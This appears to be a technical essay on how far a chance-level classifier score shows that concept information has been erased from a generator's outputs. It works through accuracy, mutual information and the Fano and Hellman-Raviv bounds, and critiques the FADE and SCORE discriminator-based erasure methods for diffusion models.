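# What a classifier at chance shows about the information left in outputs

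## Concepts, outputs and classifiers: the quantities involved

Concept erasure means altering a trained system so that a chosen concept no longer appears in its outputs. Much of the recent work concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The concept might be a celebrity's face, a painter's style or nudity, and the developer wants to remove it from the model and keep everything else. Researchers have a similar aim when they try to remove gender from the numerical vectors that represent a text, as do engineers who pad encrypted web traffic so that an eavesdropper cannot tell which page a user is loading. Checking whether the removal worked is hard. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) wrote in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that it is unclear how thoroughly existing methods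 erase their targets.

In one common check, the tester writes prompts that mention the concept and matching prompts that do not, generates outputs from both, and trains a classifier to tell which kind of prompt produced each output. If the classifier does no better than chance, the tester concludes that the outputs carry no information about the concept. *FADE* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) draws this inference for a method that fine-tunes an image generator against such a classifier, stating that once the classifier cannot tell the two sets of images apart, the outputs "no longer carry information about the concept". A companion paper, *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), says explicitly that a measured error rate near one half allows a confident claim that the leakage is negligible.

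The premise of that inference is about accuracy, but its conclusion is about information. These are different quantities, and we need a few definitions to see how far accuracy can stand in for information.

### A generator with three pictures

The *concept variable*, C, is the random variable for the value of the concept behind an output. In both papers by Fu and colleagues, C is 1 if the prompt contains the concept and 0 if it does not. The *output*, X, is what the observer sees and the classifier takes as input. Here it is an image, but it could also be a text, a vector or a record of network traffic.

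Suppose that a developer has edited an image generator to forget dogs, and that the edited model can draw only three pictures: a kennel, a lawn and a street. Half of the prompts mention a dog. When the prompt mentions one, the model draws the kennel half the time and the lawn half the time. When it does not, the model draws the lawn a quarter of the time and the street otherwise. (The probabilities come from a worked case in Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, where the outputs are intervals on a line.)

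| Picture | Probability if the prompt mentions a dog | Probability if it does not | Overall probability | Posterior for "dog" | Uncertainty left, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennel | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2/3 | 0.918 |
| Street | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

None of the pictures has a dog in it, so the *detection rate*, the share of outputs in which a recogniser finds the concept, is zero. The erasure is perfect by that standard, although the pictures clearly still depend on the prompt.

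C and X are *independent* when the output has the same distribution whatever the value of the concept:

P(X = x | C = 1) = P(X = x | C = 0) for every x.

In the table this would mean that the first two columns of numbers agree in every row, and they agree in none. *Total variation distance* (TV) measures how badly they disagree. It is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event, where an event may be a single picture or a set of them:

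TV = max over events A of | P(X in A | C = 1) − P(X in A | C = 0) |.

The event "street" has probability 0 when the prompt contains a dog and 0.75 when it doesn't. No other event has a larger gap, so TV = 0.75. Independence corresponds to TV = 0. Fu and colleagues concede in the companion paper that real systems rarely reach perfect independence, and they define a weaker goal, "ε-independence", which holds when TV is at most some small number ε.

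### The best possible guess

A *classifier* is any rule that guesses C from X. It is usually called a *discriminator* when a developer trains it against the system that produces X, training the classifier to guess C more accurately and the system to make those guesses less accurate.

To guess well, an observer needs the *posterior*, the probability of each value of C once X is known. Bayes' rule supplies it:

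P(C = 1 | X = x) = P(X = x | C = 1) P(C = 1) / P(X = x).

For the lawn this gives 0.50 × 0.5 / 0.375, or 2/3. The kennel and the street give certainty in opposite directions. The *Bayes-optimal classifier* always guesses the value with the highest posterior, and no rule has higher accuracy. Its accuracy is the *optimal accuracy*, a, which is the average over outputs of the larger posterior:

a = Σ P(x) × max P(c | x), with the maximum over values c.

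In the example, the rule is to answer "dog" for the kennel and the lawn and "no dog" for the street. Its accuracy is 0.25 × 1 + 0.375 × 2/3 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.875. The *optimal error*, e = 1 − a, is 0.125, and all of it comes from lawns that the model drew for prompts without dogs.

A score means little without a baseline. *Chance accuracy* is the best accuracy anyone can attain without looking at X, and since the best blind strategy is to name the commonest value every time, it equals the frequency of that value: max P(c). With two equally likely values it is one half. *Balanced accuracy* averages the accuracies on each value of C separately:

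½ [ P(guess 1 | C = 1) + P(guess 0 | C = 0) ].

A constant guess has a balanced accuracy of one half, no matter how much more common one value is than the other. The optimal rule above is correct on every dog prompt and on three quarters of the others, so its balanced accuracy is also 0.875. Balanced accuracy equals accuracy whenever the two values are equally likely.

When the two classes are equally likely, optimal accuracy is also related to total variation by a = ½ (1 + TV). In the example, TV is 0.75 and a is 0.875. Fu and colleagues use this relation in the FADE paper to argue that if their discriminator cannot exceed 55% accuracy, the total variation distance is at most 0.1. The probability of any event, including "the image contains the concept", would then differ by at most 0.1 between the two kinds of prompt.

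### Uncertainty in bits

Information theory starts from the observer's uncertainty about C. *Entropy* measures it:

H(C) = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c).

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. Two equally likely values have an entropy of exactly 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, a paper on how to score the confidence that accompanies a judgement, gives the example of an observer who is 70% confident in one of two values and still has 0.88 bit of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Mild confidence removes very little uncertainty, and most of the reduction comes only as the posterior approaches 0 or 1.

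*Conditional entropy*, H(C|X), is the uncertainty that remains on average after the observer has seen the output:

H(C|X) = Σ P(x) H(C | X = x).

The kennel and the street leave nothing. The lawn leaves 0.918 bit and turns up with probability 0.375, so H(C|X) = 0.344 bit. *Mutual information* is the difference between the uncertainty before and after:

I(C;X) = H(C) − H(C|X) = 1 − 0.344 = 0.656 bit.

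The mutual information between the concept C and the outputs X is zero exactly when the two are independent, so it is a natural target for erasure. The *residual information* is the mutual information that remains after attempted erasure. The toy generator never draws a dog, yet about two thirds of the original bit remains.

### Equal accuracy, unequal information

A guess records which value is more likely, but not how much more likely. The optimal rule guesses "dog" both for a kennel, which makes a dog certain, and for a lawn, which only makes one more likely. Someone who hears only the guesses hears "dog" with probability 0.625, and that guess is correct 80% of the time. Otherwise they hear "no dog", which is always correct. Hu calculates the information those guesses convey, which is 0.549 bit. The remaining 0.107 bit is lost because the guess doesn't distinguish a kennel from a lawn.

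Accuracy is a coarser measure still. The optimal accuracy is the observer's average confidence in its best guess, so it can be the same for outputs that carry different amounts of information. For example, suppose a concept has two equally likely values. If half the outputs reveal the value completely and the other half leave it at fifty-fifty, the optimal accuracy is 75%. It is also 75% if every output leaves the observer 75% confident. The remaining entropy averages 0.5 bit in the first case and 0.811 bit in the second, so the outputs carry 0.5 bit about the concept in the first case and only 0.189 bit in the second.

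The dog generator's mutual information can also change while its optimal accuracy stays at 87.5%. If every picture leaves the observer exactly 87.5% sure of one value or the other, the mutual information drops from 0.656 to 0.456 bit. If instead three quarters of the pictures reveal the value with certainty and the other quarter give no information about it, the mutual information is 0.75 bit. These are the lowest and highest amounts possible at that accuracy for two equally likely values, though this needs a proof. Hu makes the general point that mutual information and accuracy are not related one-to-one, and that the possible pairs form a band.

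Accuracy and mutual information can therefore rank systems in opposite orders. *Applications of Information Theory Methods for Evolutionary Optimization of Chemical Computers* constructs an example to show that higher mutual information need not mean higher accuracy, although earlier work by the same author had used it as a convenient substitute for accuracy. The example has equal numbers of records of two types and a classifier with two possible answers. To illustrate, suppose there are 100 records of each type. One classifier mislabels 20 of each, so its accuracy is 80%, and its answers carry 0.278 bit about the type. Another mislabels none of the first type and 45 of the second. Its accuracy is only 77.5%, but its answers carry 0.352 bit, because it is always right when it labels a record as the second type. *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno,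 2014) treats such reversals as a general defect of accuracy, the "accuracy paradox", in which a model with lower accuracy can have more predictive power.

### When one value is rare

The two measures differ more when one class is more common than the other. Hu considers a single-number output that follows a bell curve for each of two classes, with the centres two standard deviations apart. When the classes are equally common, the optimal accuracy is 84% and chance accuracy is 50%. If the curves stay the same but the classes are split 99 to 1, the optimal accuracy is about 99.05% and chance accuracy is 99%, a difference small enough that an observer could miss it. The Bayes-optimal classifier here misses 90% of the rare class because this minimizes its total errors.

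In another of Hu's cases, the common class makes up 80% of the outputs. Both classes' outputs follow bell curves centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for the common class and 1 for the rare one. An output of exactly zero raises the posterior for the rare class from one fifth to one third, and an output far from zero pushes it towards zero. Since the posterior never reaches one half, the Bayes-optimal classifier always names the common class, so its guesses carry no information at all and its accuracy is 80%, exactly chance.

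Yet C and X are dependent, and a classifier can use the dependence. Hu compares the optimal rule with one that maximises mutual information. This second rule assigns everything within 1.77 of zero to the rare class and finds about 92% of the rare cases. Its overall accuracy is 48.6%, well below chance, but its balanced accuracy is about 65% and its guesses carry roughly 0.06 bit of C's 0.72 bit of entropy. So when the values of C are not equally common, a chance-level score does not establish independence, even for the best possible classifier. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem in the FADE paper because their training typically uses the two kinds of prompt equally often.

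### Three questions about a chance-level score

Suppose a concept's two values are equally likely and a classifier predicts them from the outputs with about 50% accuracy. We should ask three questions before concluding that the outputs are independent of the concept.

A reported accuracy comes from one classifier fitted to a limited number of examples, and that classifier may not be the best possible one. The optimal accuracy is a property of C and X, so it is the same whichever classifier is trained. For FADE, Fu and colleagues prove a theorem about independence that assumes an ideal discriminator, but the classifier they propose is either a relatively small image network or one built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions.

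Mutual information is zero only when the variables are exactly independent, and experiments give only approximate values. The FADE paper reports "near 50%" for its own results and uses 55% in its total variation argument, while the companion paper reports an error of approximately 0.5. Each of these values is compatible with some mutual information, and it matters how much.

In these papers, C records whether the prompt contained the concept. A person with something at stake may care about a different fact, or about one particular output, whereas the classifier's score is an average over thousands. That person may also have information that the classifier was not given. If they already know K, the relevant quantity is the *conditional information*, I(C;X|K), which is the information X adds about C once K is known.

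## How the best possible accuracy bounds mutual information

Suppose a concept has two equally likely values. If the best possible classifier guesses them with exactly 50% accuracy, the outputs carry no information about the concept. If it reaches 51% or 55%, the outputs carry some information. The accuracy doesn't determine the exact amount, but it sets a minimum and a maximum, which both follow from the shape of the binary entropy curve.

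### Two averages of the same posterior

Write p for the posterior probability that C = 1 after an observer has seen a particular output. It varies from output to output.

The Bayes-optimal classifier guesses the likelier value, so it is wrong with the probability of the less likely one, which is min(p, 1 − p). The optimal error is the average of this over all outputs. With E[ ] standing for that average,

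e = E[ min(p, 1 − p) ].

The uncertainty that a single output leaves is the *binary entropy* of p,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and its average is the conditional entropy:

H(C|X) = E[ h(p) ].

So error and remaining uncertainty are averages of two functions of the same number, p. If one function is larger than the other at every p, its average is also larger, however p is distributed.

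On a graph, min(p, 1 − p) is a tent with its feet at p = 0 and p = 1 and a peak of 1/2 in the middle. The binary entropy is a smooth arch with the same feet and a peak of 1. If we double the height of the tent, the two shapes touch at both feet and at the peak. Everywhere else the arch is higher, because it is concave: it bends downwards throughout, so it lies above any straight line that joins two of its points. Hence

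h(p) ≥ 2 min(p, 1 − p),

with equality only at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. At p = 0.1, for example, the arch stands at 0.469 and the doubled tent at 0.2.

Averaging both sides gives H(C|X) ≥ 2e. Two equally likely values have an entropy of 1 bit, so

I(C;X) = 1 − H(C|X) ≤ 1 − 2e = 2a − 1.

This is the ceiling on the information. It equals the total variation distance, since a = ½(1 + TV).

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, prove the inequality in this way. They were after something else, a bound on the error of a classifier in cases where the exact error is impractical to compute, so they state it as e ≤ ½H(C|X). (Their symbol for H(C|X) is I, which a modern reader can easily take for mutual information.)

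The factor of one half is needed to show that the outputs carry no information about the concept when the best classifier is at chance. Rényi had already shown that e ≤ H(C|X), and Hellman and Raviv present their result as a tightening of his. At e = ½, Rényi's bound guarantees only that at least half a bit of uncertainty remains, so the outputs could still carry up to half a bit about the concept. The tighter bound raises H(C|X) to the full bit, so the outputs carry no information about it.

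### The floor

The same arch gives a limit in the other direction. It is symmetric, so h(p) = h(min(p, 1 − p)). And for any concave function, the average of its values is at most its value at the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Therefore

H(C|X) = E[ h(min(p, 1 − p)) ] ≤ h( E[ min(p, 1 − p) ] ) = h(e).

Since h(e) = h(a), the mutual information satisfies

I(C;X) ≥ 1 − h(a).

This is the two-valued case of *Fano's inequality*, a standard result of information theory. Textbooks usually use it to show that errors must be frequent when a lot of uncertainty remains. It also gives a lower bound on how much an observer must have learned to guess with a given accuracy.

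Showing that the outputs carry little information requires an upper bound on mutual information. Fano's formula gives a lower bound, and the two are easy to confuse. At an optimal accuracy of 51%, the outputs carry at least 0.0003 bit by Fano's formula and at most 0.02 bit by the upper bound.

For the dog generator, the two formulas give the limits of 0.456 and 0.75 bit stated earlier.

### Rare giveaways and faint hints

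Both limits are attainable, by outputs that look very different. Suppose the developer edits the generator again and lowers the best possible accuracy to 51%.

In one version of the edited model, 98% of prompts of either kind produce a lawn. The other 2% produce a kennel if the prompt mentions a dog and a street if it does not. An observer who sees a lawn can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right, while a kennel or a street reveals which kind of prompt produced it. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.51. The posterior probability that the prompt mentions a dog is always 0, ½ or 1. At these values, the binary entropy equals twice the smaller of the two posterior probabilities, so the mutual information reaches its upper bound of 0.02 bit.

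In a second version, the model draws only lawns and streets, with a lawn for 51% of the prompts with a dog and 49% of those without. Every picture leaves the observer 51% sure of one answer or the other. Because this confidence is the same for every picture, averaging before or after applying h gives the same result, and the mutual information equals its lower bound, 0.0003 bit.

Allowing the classifier to abstain reveals a difference between the two versions that accuracy does not. Hellman and Raviv analyse such a classifier, which gives a label only when its highest posterior probability reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would label 2% of the pictures from the version with occasional kennels and streets, all correctly, and none from the version with faint hints.

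Every amount of mutual information between the lower and upper bounds is possible too. The developer could run one version on some days and the other on the rest, with the date stamped in the corner of each picture. The optimal accuracy would stay at 51%, and the mutual information would be a weighted average of 0.0003 and 0.02. So nobody can tighten either bound using the accuracy alone. Feder and Merhav (1994), in *Relations between entropy and error probability*, likewise describe Fano's inequality and its converse as sharp.

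| Optimal accuracy | Floor (Fano), bits | Ceiling (Hellman and Raviv), bits | Ceiling ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.51 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 69 |
| 0.55 | 0.0072 | 0.10 | 14 |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 0.20 | 6.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.531 | 0.80 | 1.5 |

Both limits fall to zero at exact chance, but the floor falls faster. If a = ½ + δ for a small δ, the ceiling is 2δ and the floor is roughly 2.9δ². The entropy arch is flat at its top, so a posterior slightly away from fifty-fifty has lost almost no entropy, whereas the tent that sets the ceiling comes to a sharp point there. The ratio of the ceiling to the floor is therefore largest close to chance, which is where a successful erasure puts the score.

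The upper bound on mutual information falls slowly as the optimal accuracy approaches chance, so guaranteeing small leakage requires an accuracy very close to 50%. To guarantee that no more than 0.001 bit remains, the optimal accuracy must be 50.05% or less. At 55%, the figure in the FADE paper's total variation argument, the outputs may still carry 0.1 bit, which could mean that one picture in ten reveals the prompt outright.

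How much this matters depends on the use. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) study methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier's decision. One way to test a ranking is to delete the top pixels, retrain the classifier on the rest, and measure the drop in accuracy. In analyzing this test, they use mutual information as a proxy for the attainable accuracy because, they argue, more information "almost always leads to higher accuracy". They describe the limits that information sets on accuracy as strong for two equally likely classes.

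The substitution is reasonable when the differences in information are large, but riskier near chance. If outputs carry 0.02 bit about the concept, the best possible accuracy can be 51% when a few outputs reveal the concept completely, or 58% when every output gives weak evidence of it. A tester would probably report those two scores very differently.

### When one value is rarer

So far the two values have been equally likely. Let the concept now have frequency q, below one half. The comparison between the arch and the doubled tent never used the frequencies, so H(C|X) ≥ 2e still holds. What changes is the starting entropy, which is now h(q) instead of 1 bit:

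I(C;X) ≤ h(q) − 2e.

An observer who always names the commoner value is wrong with probability q, so the optimal error can't be larger than that. *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error* (2013) notes that studies of these bounds generally neglect this limit. An optimal accuracy at chance means e = q, and the ceiling becomes

I(C;X) ≤ h(q) − 2q.

This is zero at q = ½, as before, and positive for any other q above zero. If one prompt in ten mentions a dog, C has 0.47 bit of entropy, and the outputs can carry 0.27 bit of information about C even when the Bayes-optimal accuracy is 90%, which is exactly chance.

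Sason and Verdú, in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2017), give a pair of variables for which the bound holds with equality. To adapt their example to pictures, suppose that 10% of prompts mention a dog and that the model always draws a lawn for them. For the other prompts, it draws a lawn one time in nine and a street otherwise. Lawns then make up 20% of all pictures, and half of them come from dog prompts. An observer who sees a street knows that the prompt didn't mention a dog. For an observer who sees a lawn, the probability of a dog prompt rises from 10% to 50%, which is a large change but still gives no reason to prefer the guess "dog". Always answering "no dog" is therefore as accurate as any other strategy.

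The amount that can hide in this way is greatest at q = 0.2, where it is 0.32 bit out of 0.72. (The slope of h(q) − 2q is log₂((1 − q)/q) − 2, which is zero when the common value is four times as frequent as the rare one.) For rarer concepts the amount shrinks, but it becomes a larger share of what there is to know:

| Frequency of the concept | Entropy of C, bits | Information possible at chance accuracy, bits | Share of the entropy |
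|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.322 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 0.469 | 0.269 | 57% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.061 | 75% |

Balanced accuracy closes this gap. Take any rule that answers "dog" for some set A of outputs and "no dog" for the rest. Its balanced accuracy is

½ [ 1 + P(X in A | C = 1) − P(X in A | C = 0) ].

The best choice of A maximizes the difference between the two probabilities, and this maximum is TV by definition. So the best balanced accuracy is ½(1 + TV), no matter how rare the concept is. It equals one half only if TV is zero, which means that C and X are independent. In the example with lawns and streets, TV is 8/9. The rule that predicts "dog" for every lawn has a balanced accuracy of 94%, although its ordinary accuracy is still 90%.

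A ceiling on the information follows as well. The two output distributions overlap by 1 − TV. We can therefore imagine that the system tosses a hidden coin for each output. With probability 1 − TV it draws from a shared distribution and ignores the concept, and with probability TV it draws from a distribution specific to the concept's value. This procedure produces exactly the right outputs. Even an observer who could see the coin would learn nothing from the shared draws and at most h(q) bits from each of the others. Hence

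I(C;X) ≤ TV × h(q).

If one prompt in ten mentions a dog and the best possible balanced accuracy is 51%, the outputs carry at most 0.02 × 0.469, or just over 0.009, bits of information about whether the prompt mentions a dog.

This works only if the rule is optimized for balanced accuracy. In the lawn example, always answering "no dog" ties for the highest ordinary accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is exactly one half, even though the outputs carry 0.27 bit of information. Measuring the balanced accuracy of a classifier optimized for ordinary accuracy may therefore miss the dependence. The tester can instead use equal numbers of outputs for each value of the concept. Assigning different penalties to the two kinds of error has the same effect. In Hu's general decision rule, the classifier compares the weighted likelihoods of the two values with a threshold that depends on the ratio of the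 penalties. If the frequency of dogs is one in ten, the penalty for a missed dog would have to be nine times the penalty for a false alarm. The rule then answers "dog" whenever an output raises the probability of a dog at all.

### More than two values

Suppose a concept, such as which of 100 artists a prompt names, has M equally likely values. Its entropy is then log₂ M, and chance accuracy is 1/M.

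Prasad (2014), in *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds*, gives a two-step proof of a simple ceiling. The conditional entropy is the average of −log₂ of the posterior of the true value. No posterior is larger than the largest one, so replacing it by the largest can only lower the average:

H(C|X) ≥ E[ −log₂ (largest posterior) ].

The function −log₂ is convex (it bends upwards), so Jensen's inequality runs the other way from before, and moving the average inside lowers the result again. The average of the largest posterior is the optimal accuracy, which leaves H(C|X) ≥ −log₂ a. Subtracting from log₂ M,

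I(C;X) ≤ log₂ M − log₂(1/a) = log₂(M × a).

If the best possible classifier is exactly at chance, M × a = 1 and the upper bound on mutual information is zero. Chance accuracy for that classifier therefore implies independence for any number of equally likely values.

When accuracy is slightly above chance, however, the upper bound on mutual information is higher than a reader used to two values might expect. With 100 values, an accuracy of 2% allows up to 1 bit and an accuracy of 10% allows up to 3.3 bits, out of a total of 6.6. For example, if each output rules out 50 of the 100 artists and leaves the other 50 equally likely, the observer gains exactly 1 bit, but the best guess is still right only 2% of the time. At 10%, each output could narrow the 100 candidates down to 10 equally likely ones.

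The corresponding floor needs Fano's inequality in its general form,

H(C|X) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1).

Suppose someone has the classifier's guess and wants to find the true value. They can first ask whether the guess is right, and the answer gives at most h(e) bits. In the fraction e of cases where the guess is wrong, they must also ask which of the other M − 1 values is correct, and that answer gives at most log₂(M − 1) bits. With 100 values and 2% accuracy, the floor on the mutual information is 0.0056 bit, and the ceiling is nearly 180 times as high. At 10% accuracy, the floor is 0.21 bit.

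The ceiling log₂(M × a) is exact when 1/a is a whole number, since an output can then leave exactly 1/a values equally likely. For other values of a, it is slightly too high, and a piecewise-linear bound is tighter. With three equally likely values and an optimal accuracy of 40%, for example, the simple formula gives a ceiling of log₂ 1.2 = 0.263 bit. The first step in finding the achievable maximum is to consider a single output whose largest posterior is 0.4. Sason and Verdú (2017) show in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, the longer version of their paper, that the uncertainty of such an output is smallest when the probability is concentrated on as few values as possible. Here the posteriors are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which leave 1.52 bits of uncertainty.

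A mixture of outputs can leave less uncertainty on average at the same accuracy. If 40% of outputs narrow the three values to two and the other 60% reveal nothing, the accuracy is 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.4, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.585 = 1.351 bits. The outputs then carry 1.585 − 1.351 = 0.234 bits, which is the true maximum at this accuracy.

The general bound follows the same recipe. An output that leaves k values equally likely has an accuracy of 1/k and an uncertainty of log₂ k. Mark those points on a graph of uncertainty against accuracy, one for each whole number k, and join neighbours with straight lines. The average uncertainty can't fall below this chain of segments. For an accuracy between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k,

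H(C|X) ≥ log₂ k + k(k + 1) log₂((k + 1)/k) × (1/k − a).

With k = 1, which covers every accuracy from 50% to 100%, the right-hand side is 2(1 − a) = 2e. This is Hellman and Raviv's bound. It is the last line segment, and the only one when there are two values. With 100 values and an accuracy of a few per cent, the marked points are so close together that the simple formula is almost as good.

Prasad notes that Feder and Merhav's bounds are the tightest that can be derived from the optimal error alone, but finds them rather loose for a detector that has to locate a point source of light and identify its spectral type. He tightens them by using more of the posterior than its largest entry, and one of his refinements adds the sum of the squared posteriors. This helps a lot when each output only slightly favors one artist. If every output gives one artist a probability of 2% and spreads the other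 98% evenly over the remaining 99, the upper bound on the mutual information is 1 bit from the accuracy alone. Adding the squared posteriors lowers it to 0.0145 bit, not far above the true value of 0.0056. However, the tester has to know the posteriors to use this refinement, and accuracy was attractive because it seemed not to require them.

People have found these bounds repeatedly. Sason and Verdú trace Fano's inequality to the notes for a course that Robert Fano taught at MIT in 1952. V. A. Kovalevskij published the piecewise-linear bound in 1965, in a Russian book on reading machines. Tebbe and Dwyer obtained it again in 1968, and Feder and Merhav rediscovered it in 1994. Rényi's weaker bound dates from 1966. Chu and Chueh reached the version with the factor of one half that same year, four years before Hellman and Raviv. Baladová reached it separately, also in 1966, in *Minimum of average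 conditional entropy for given minimum probability of error*.

### What a trained classifier can establish

All of these results concern the optimal accuracy, a, but a tester has only the score of a trained classifier. The symbol â denotes the accuracy that classifier would have on an unlimited supply of fresh outputs, free of the sampling error of a finite test set. No classifier is more accurate than the Bayes-optimal one, so â ≤ a.

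Fano's inequality survives this substitution. The two-question argument works for any guesser, good or bad, and for two equally likely values it gives

I(C;X) ≥ 1 − h(â).

If a trained classifier reaches 75% accuracy, the outputs contain at least 0.19 bit of information about the concept, regardless of how the classifier was designed. If it reaches 50%, the inequality shows only that the outputs contain at least zero bits, which is true of any outputs.

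The upper bound of 2a − 1 may fail if â replaces a, because 2â − 1 may be smaller than 2a − 1 by any amount up to the full bit. For the same reason, a trained discriminator that scores 55% shows that the total variation distance is at least 0.1. Showing that it is at most 0.1 requires a further argument that no other classifier could do better. Estimating the optimal accuracy from data is a separate problem, which researchers who study encrypted web traffic have worked on.

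A small example shows how far apart â and a can be. Suppose that every picture contains a kennel and a sun, each on the left or the right. The model chooses the kennel's side by a coin toss, then puts the sun on the same side if the prompt mentions a dog and on the opposite side otherwise. A classifier that uses only the kennel's position or only the sun's scores 50%, because each object is equally likely to be on either side whether or not the prompt mentions a dog. A classifier that compares the two positions scores 100%. The outputs therefore contain the whole bit about whether the prompt mentions a dog, but a tester who had tried only the weaker classifiers would have reported accuracy at chance.

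It may seem that the fault lies with accuracy, which discards the classifier's confidence, and that a finer score would do better. The usual candidate is *log loss*. The classifier reports a probability r(c|x) for each value instead of a bare guess, and the score is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value:

L = E[ −log₂ r(C|X) ].

If the reported probabilities are the true posteriors, L equals H(C|X). Any other probabilities make it larger on average. So H(C) − L is an estimate of the mutual information that is never too high:

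H(C) − L ≤ I(C;X).

This score does detect information that accuracy can miss. In the lawn example with one dog prompt in ten, a classifier that reports a 50% probability of a dog prompt for each lawn and 0% for each street is 90% accurate, which is chance level. Its log loss is 0.2 bits, which is 0.269 bits below the starting entropy of 0.469 bits, and that difference equals all the information the outputs carry.

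But the estimate is still only a lower bound. If a classifier reports 50% for everything, its log loss on two equally likely values is 1 bit and the estimate is zero, even for the pictures of kennels and suns. An overconfident classifier can produce a negative estimate. If it is right 51% of the time but always assigns 99% probability to its answer, its log loss is about 3.3 bits and the estimate is about −2.3 bits. This lower bound is true but useless, because mutual information is never negative.

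Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) show in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* how much estimates of mutual information can depend on the classifier. They use *probes*, classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to find out what it represents, to study a speech model with 24 layers. The probes identify which of 76 words or 99 phonemes is present in a short piece of audio. Each layer computes its activity from the layer before, so the information about the word can only stay the same or decrease from one layer to the next. Yet with a simple linear probe for words, the estimate was highest in the middle of the network.

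The middle layers had put existing information into a form that a linear probe could use, rather than restoring information that had been lost. When Choi and colleagues trained the rest of the network along with the probe, which made a much more capable classifier, the estimates were higher. The extra information was already in the earlier layers, and the linear probe's estimates there were lower because of its own limits.

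Their paper also contains an inequality that limits a probe's estimate of the information, not the information itself. For two equally likely classes, the estimate from a probe with accuracy â is below â bits, so at an accuracy of 50% it is below half a bit. The best possible estimate from a probe that uses only the kennel is zero, even though the pictures it is given carry 1 bit.

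## Image generators trained until a discriminator fails

FADE and SCORE, introduced by Fu and colleagues in two 2025 preprints, both fine-tune a trained text-to-image model until a discriminator cannot tell from a picture whether the prompt named the concept. The model is either Stable Diffusion v1.5 or the larger FLUX. The discriminator supplies the training signal, and its failure serves as evidence that training has worked.

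In FADE, the developer collects prompts that name the concept and prompts that do not, and the generator produces pictures for both. The discriminator, D, takes a picture x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that the prompt named the concept. Fu and colleagues first train D on the generator's original pictures, then update D and the generator together. D learns to separate the two kinds of picture, while the generator learns to reduce the *removal loss*, the average of −log₂(1 − D(x)) over the pictures from concept prompts. The loss is high when D(x) is close to 1 for these pictures, so the generator lowers it by producing pictures that D misclassifies as coming from the other prompts.

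A second loss keeps the generator's denoising steps for ordinary pictures close to what they were. Training mostly updates the weights that respond most to the concept, many of which are in the layers that connect the prompt's words to the picture. It takes between a few hundred and a few thousand steps and stops once D outputs about 0.5 for both kinds of picture. SCORE uses similar components, with a discriminator built on CLIP and 8,000 training steps for each erasure.

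### What an ideal discriminator would establish

The central theorem of the FADE preprint is correct. If a generator reaches a removal loss of 1 bit against an ideal discriminator, its pictures carry no information about C. Let P₁(x) be the probability that the model draws x when the prompt names the concept, and P₀(x) the probability when it does not. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, the ideal discriminator outputs P₁(x)/(P₁(x) + P₀(x)), and the removal loss is the average of log₂(1 + P₁(x)/P₀(x)) over pictures from concept prompts. When the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1 and the loss is exactly 1 bit, and any difference between them raises the loss.

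The loss is also more sensitive than accuracy. The optimal accuracy is 51% for both of the edited dog generators described earlier, but their losses differ. When lawns are slightly more common for dog prompts, the removal loss against the ideal discriminator is 1.0009 bits. When 2% of dog prompts produce a kennel and 2% of the other prompts produce a street, the loss is infinite, because the ideal discriminator assigns probability 1 to a dog prompt for every kennel image. But a discriminator trained on only a few kennel images will not assign a probability of exactly 1, and Fu and colleagues stop training before full convergence to protect image quality. The theorem therefore concerns a stricter condition than the one that ends training.

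The FADE preprint's total variation argument is also right if no classifier at all can exceed 55% accuracy, but the resulting limit of 0.1 is loose. If prompts without dogs never produce a dog, a generator at this limit could still produce a dog for one dog prompt in ten. In the preprint's own comparison, UCE, an older method that rewrites some of the model's weights with a formula, leaves the object recognisable in only 5.4% of pictures.

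### A ceiling that rises with the error

The SCORE preprint tries to turn the discriminator's error into a limit on the leakage. Its Theorem 4.2, in bits, is

I(C;X) ≤ log₂( 1 / (1 − 2e) ).

This can't be right, because the formula goes up as the error goes up. A higher optimal error means that the pictures are harder to tell apart, so the most they can reveal should fall. For two equally likely values, the numbers come out as follows:

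| Optimal error | Theorem 4.2, bits | Least possible information, bits | Greatest possible information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.125 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 3.3 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| 0.49 | 5.6 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

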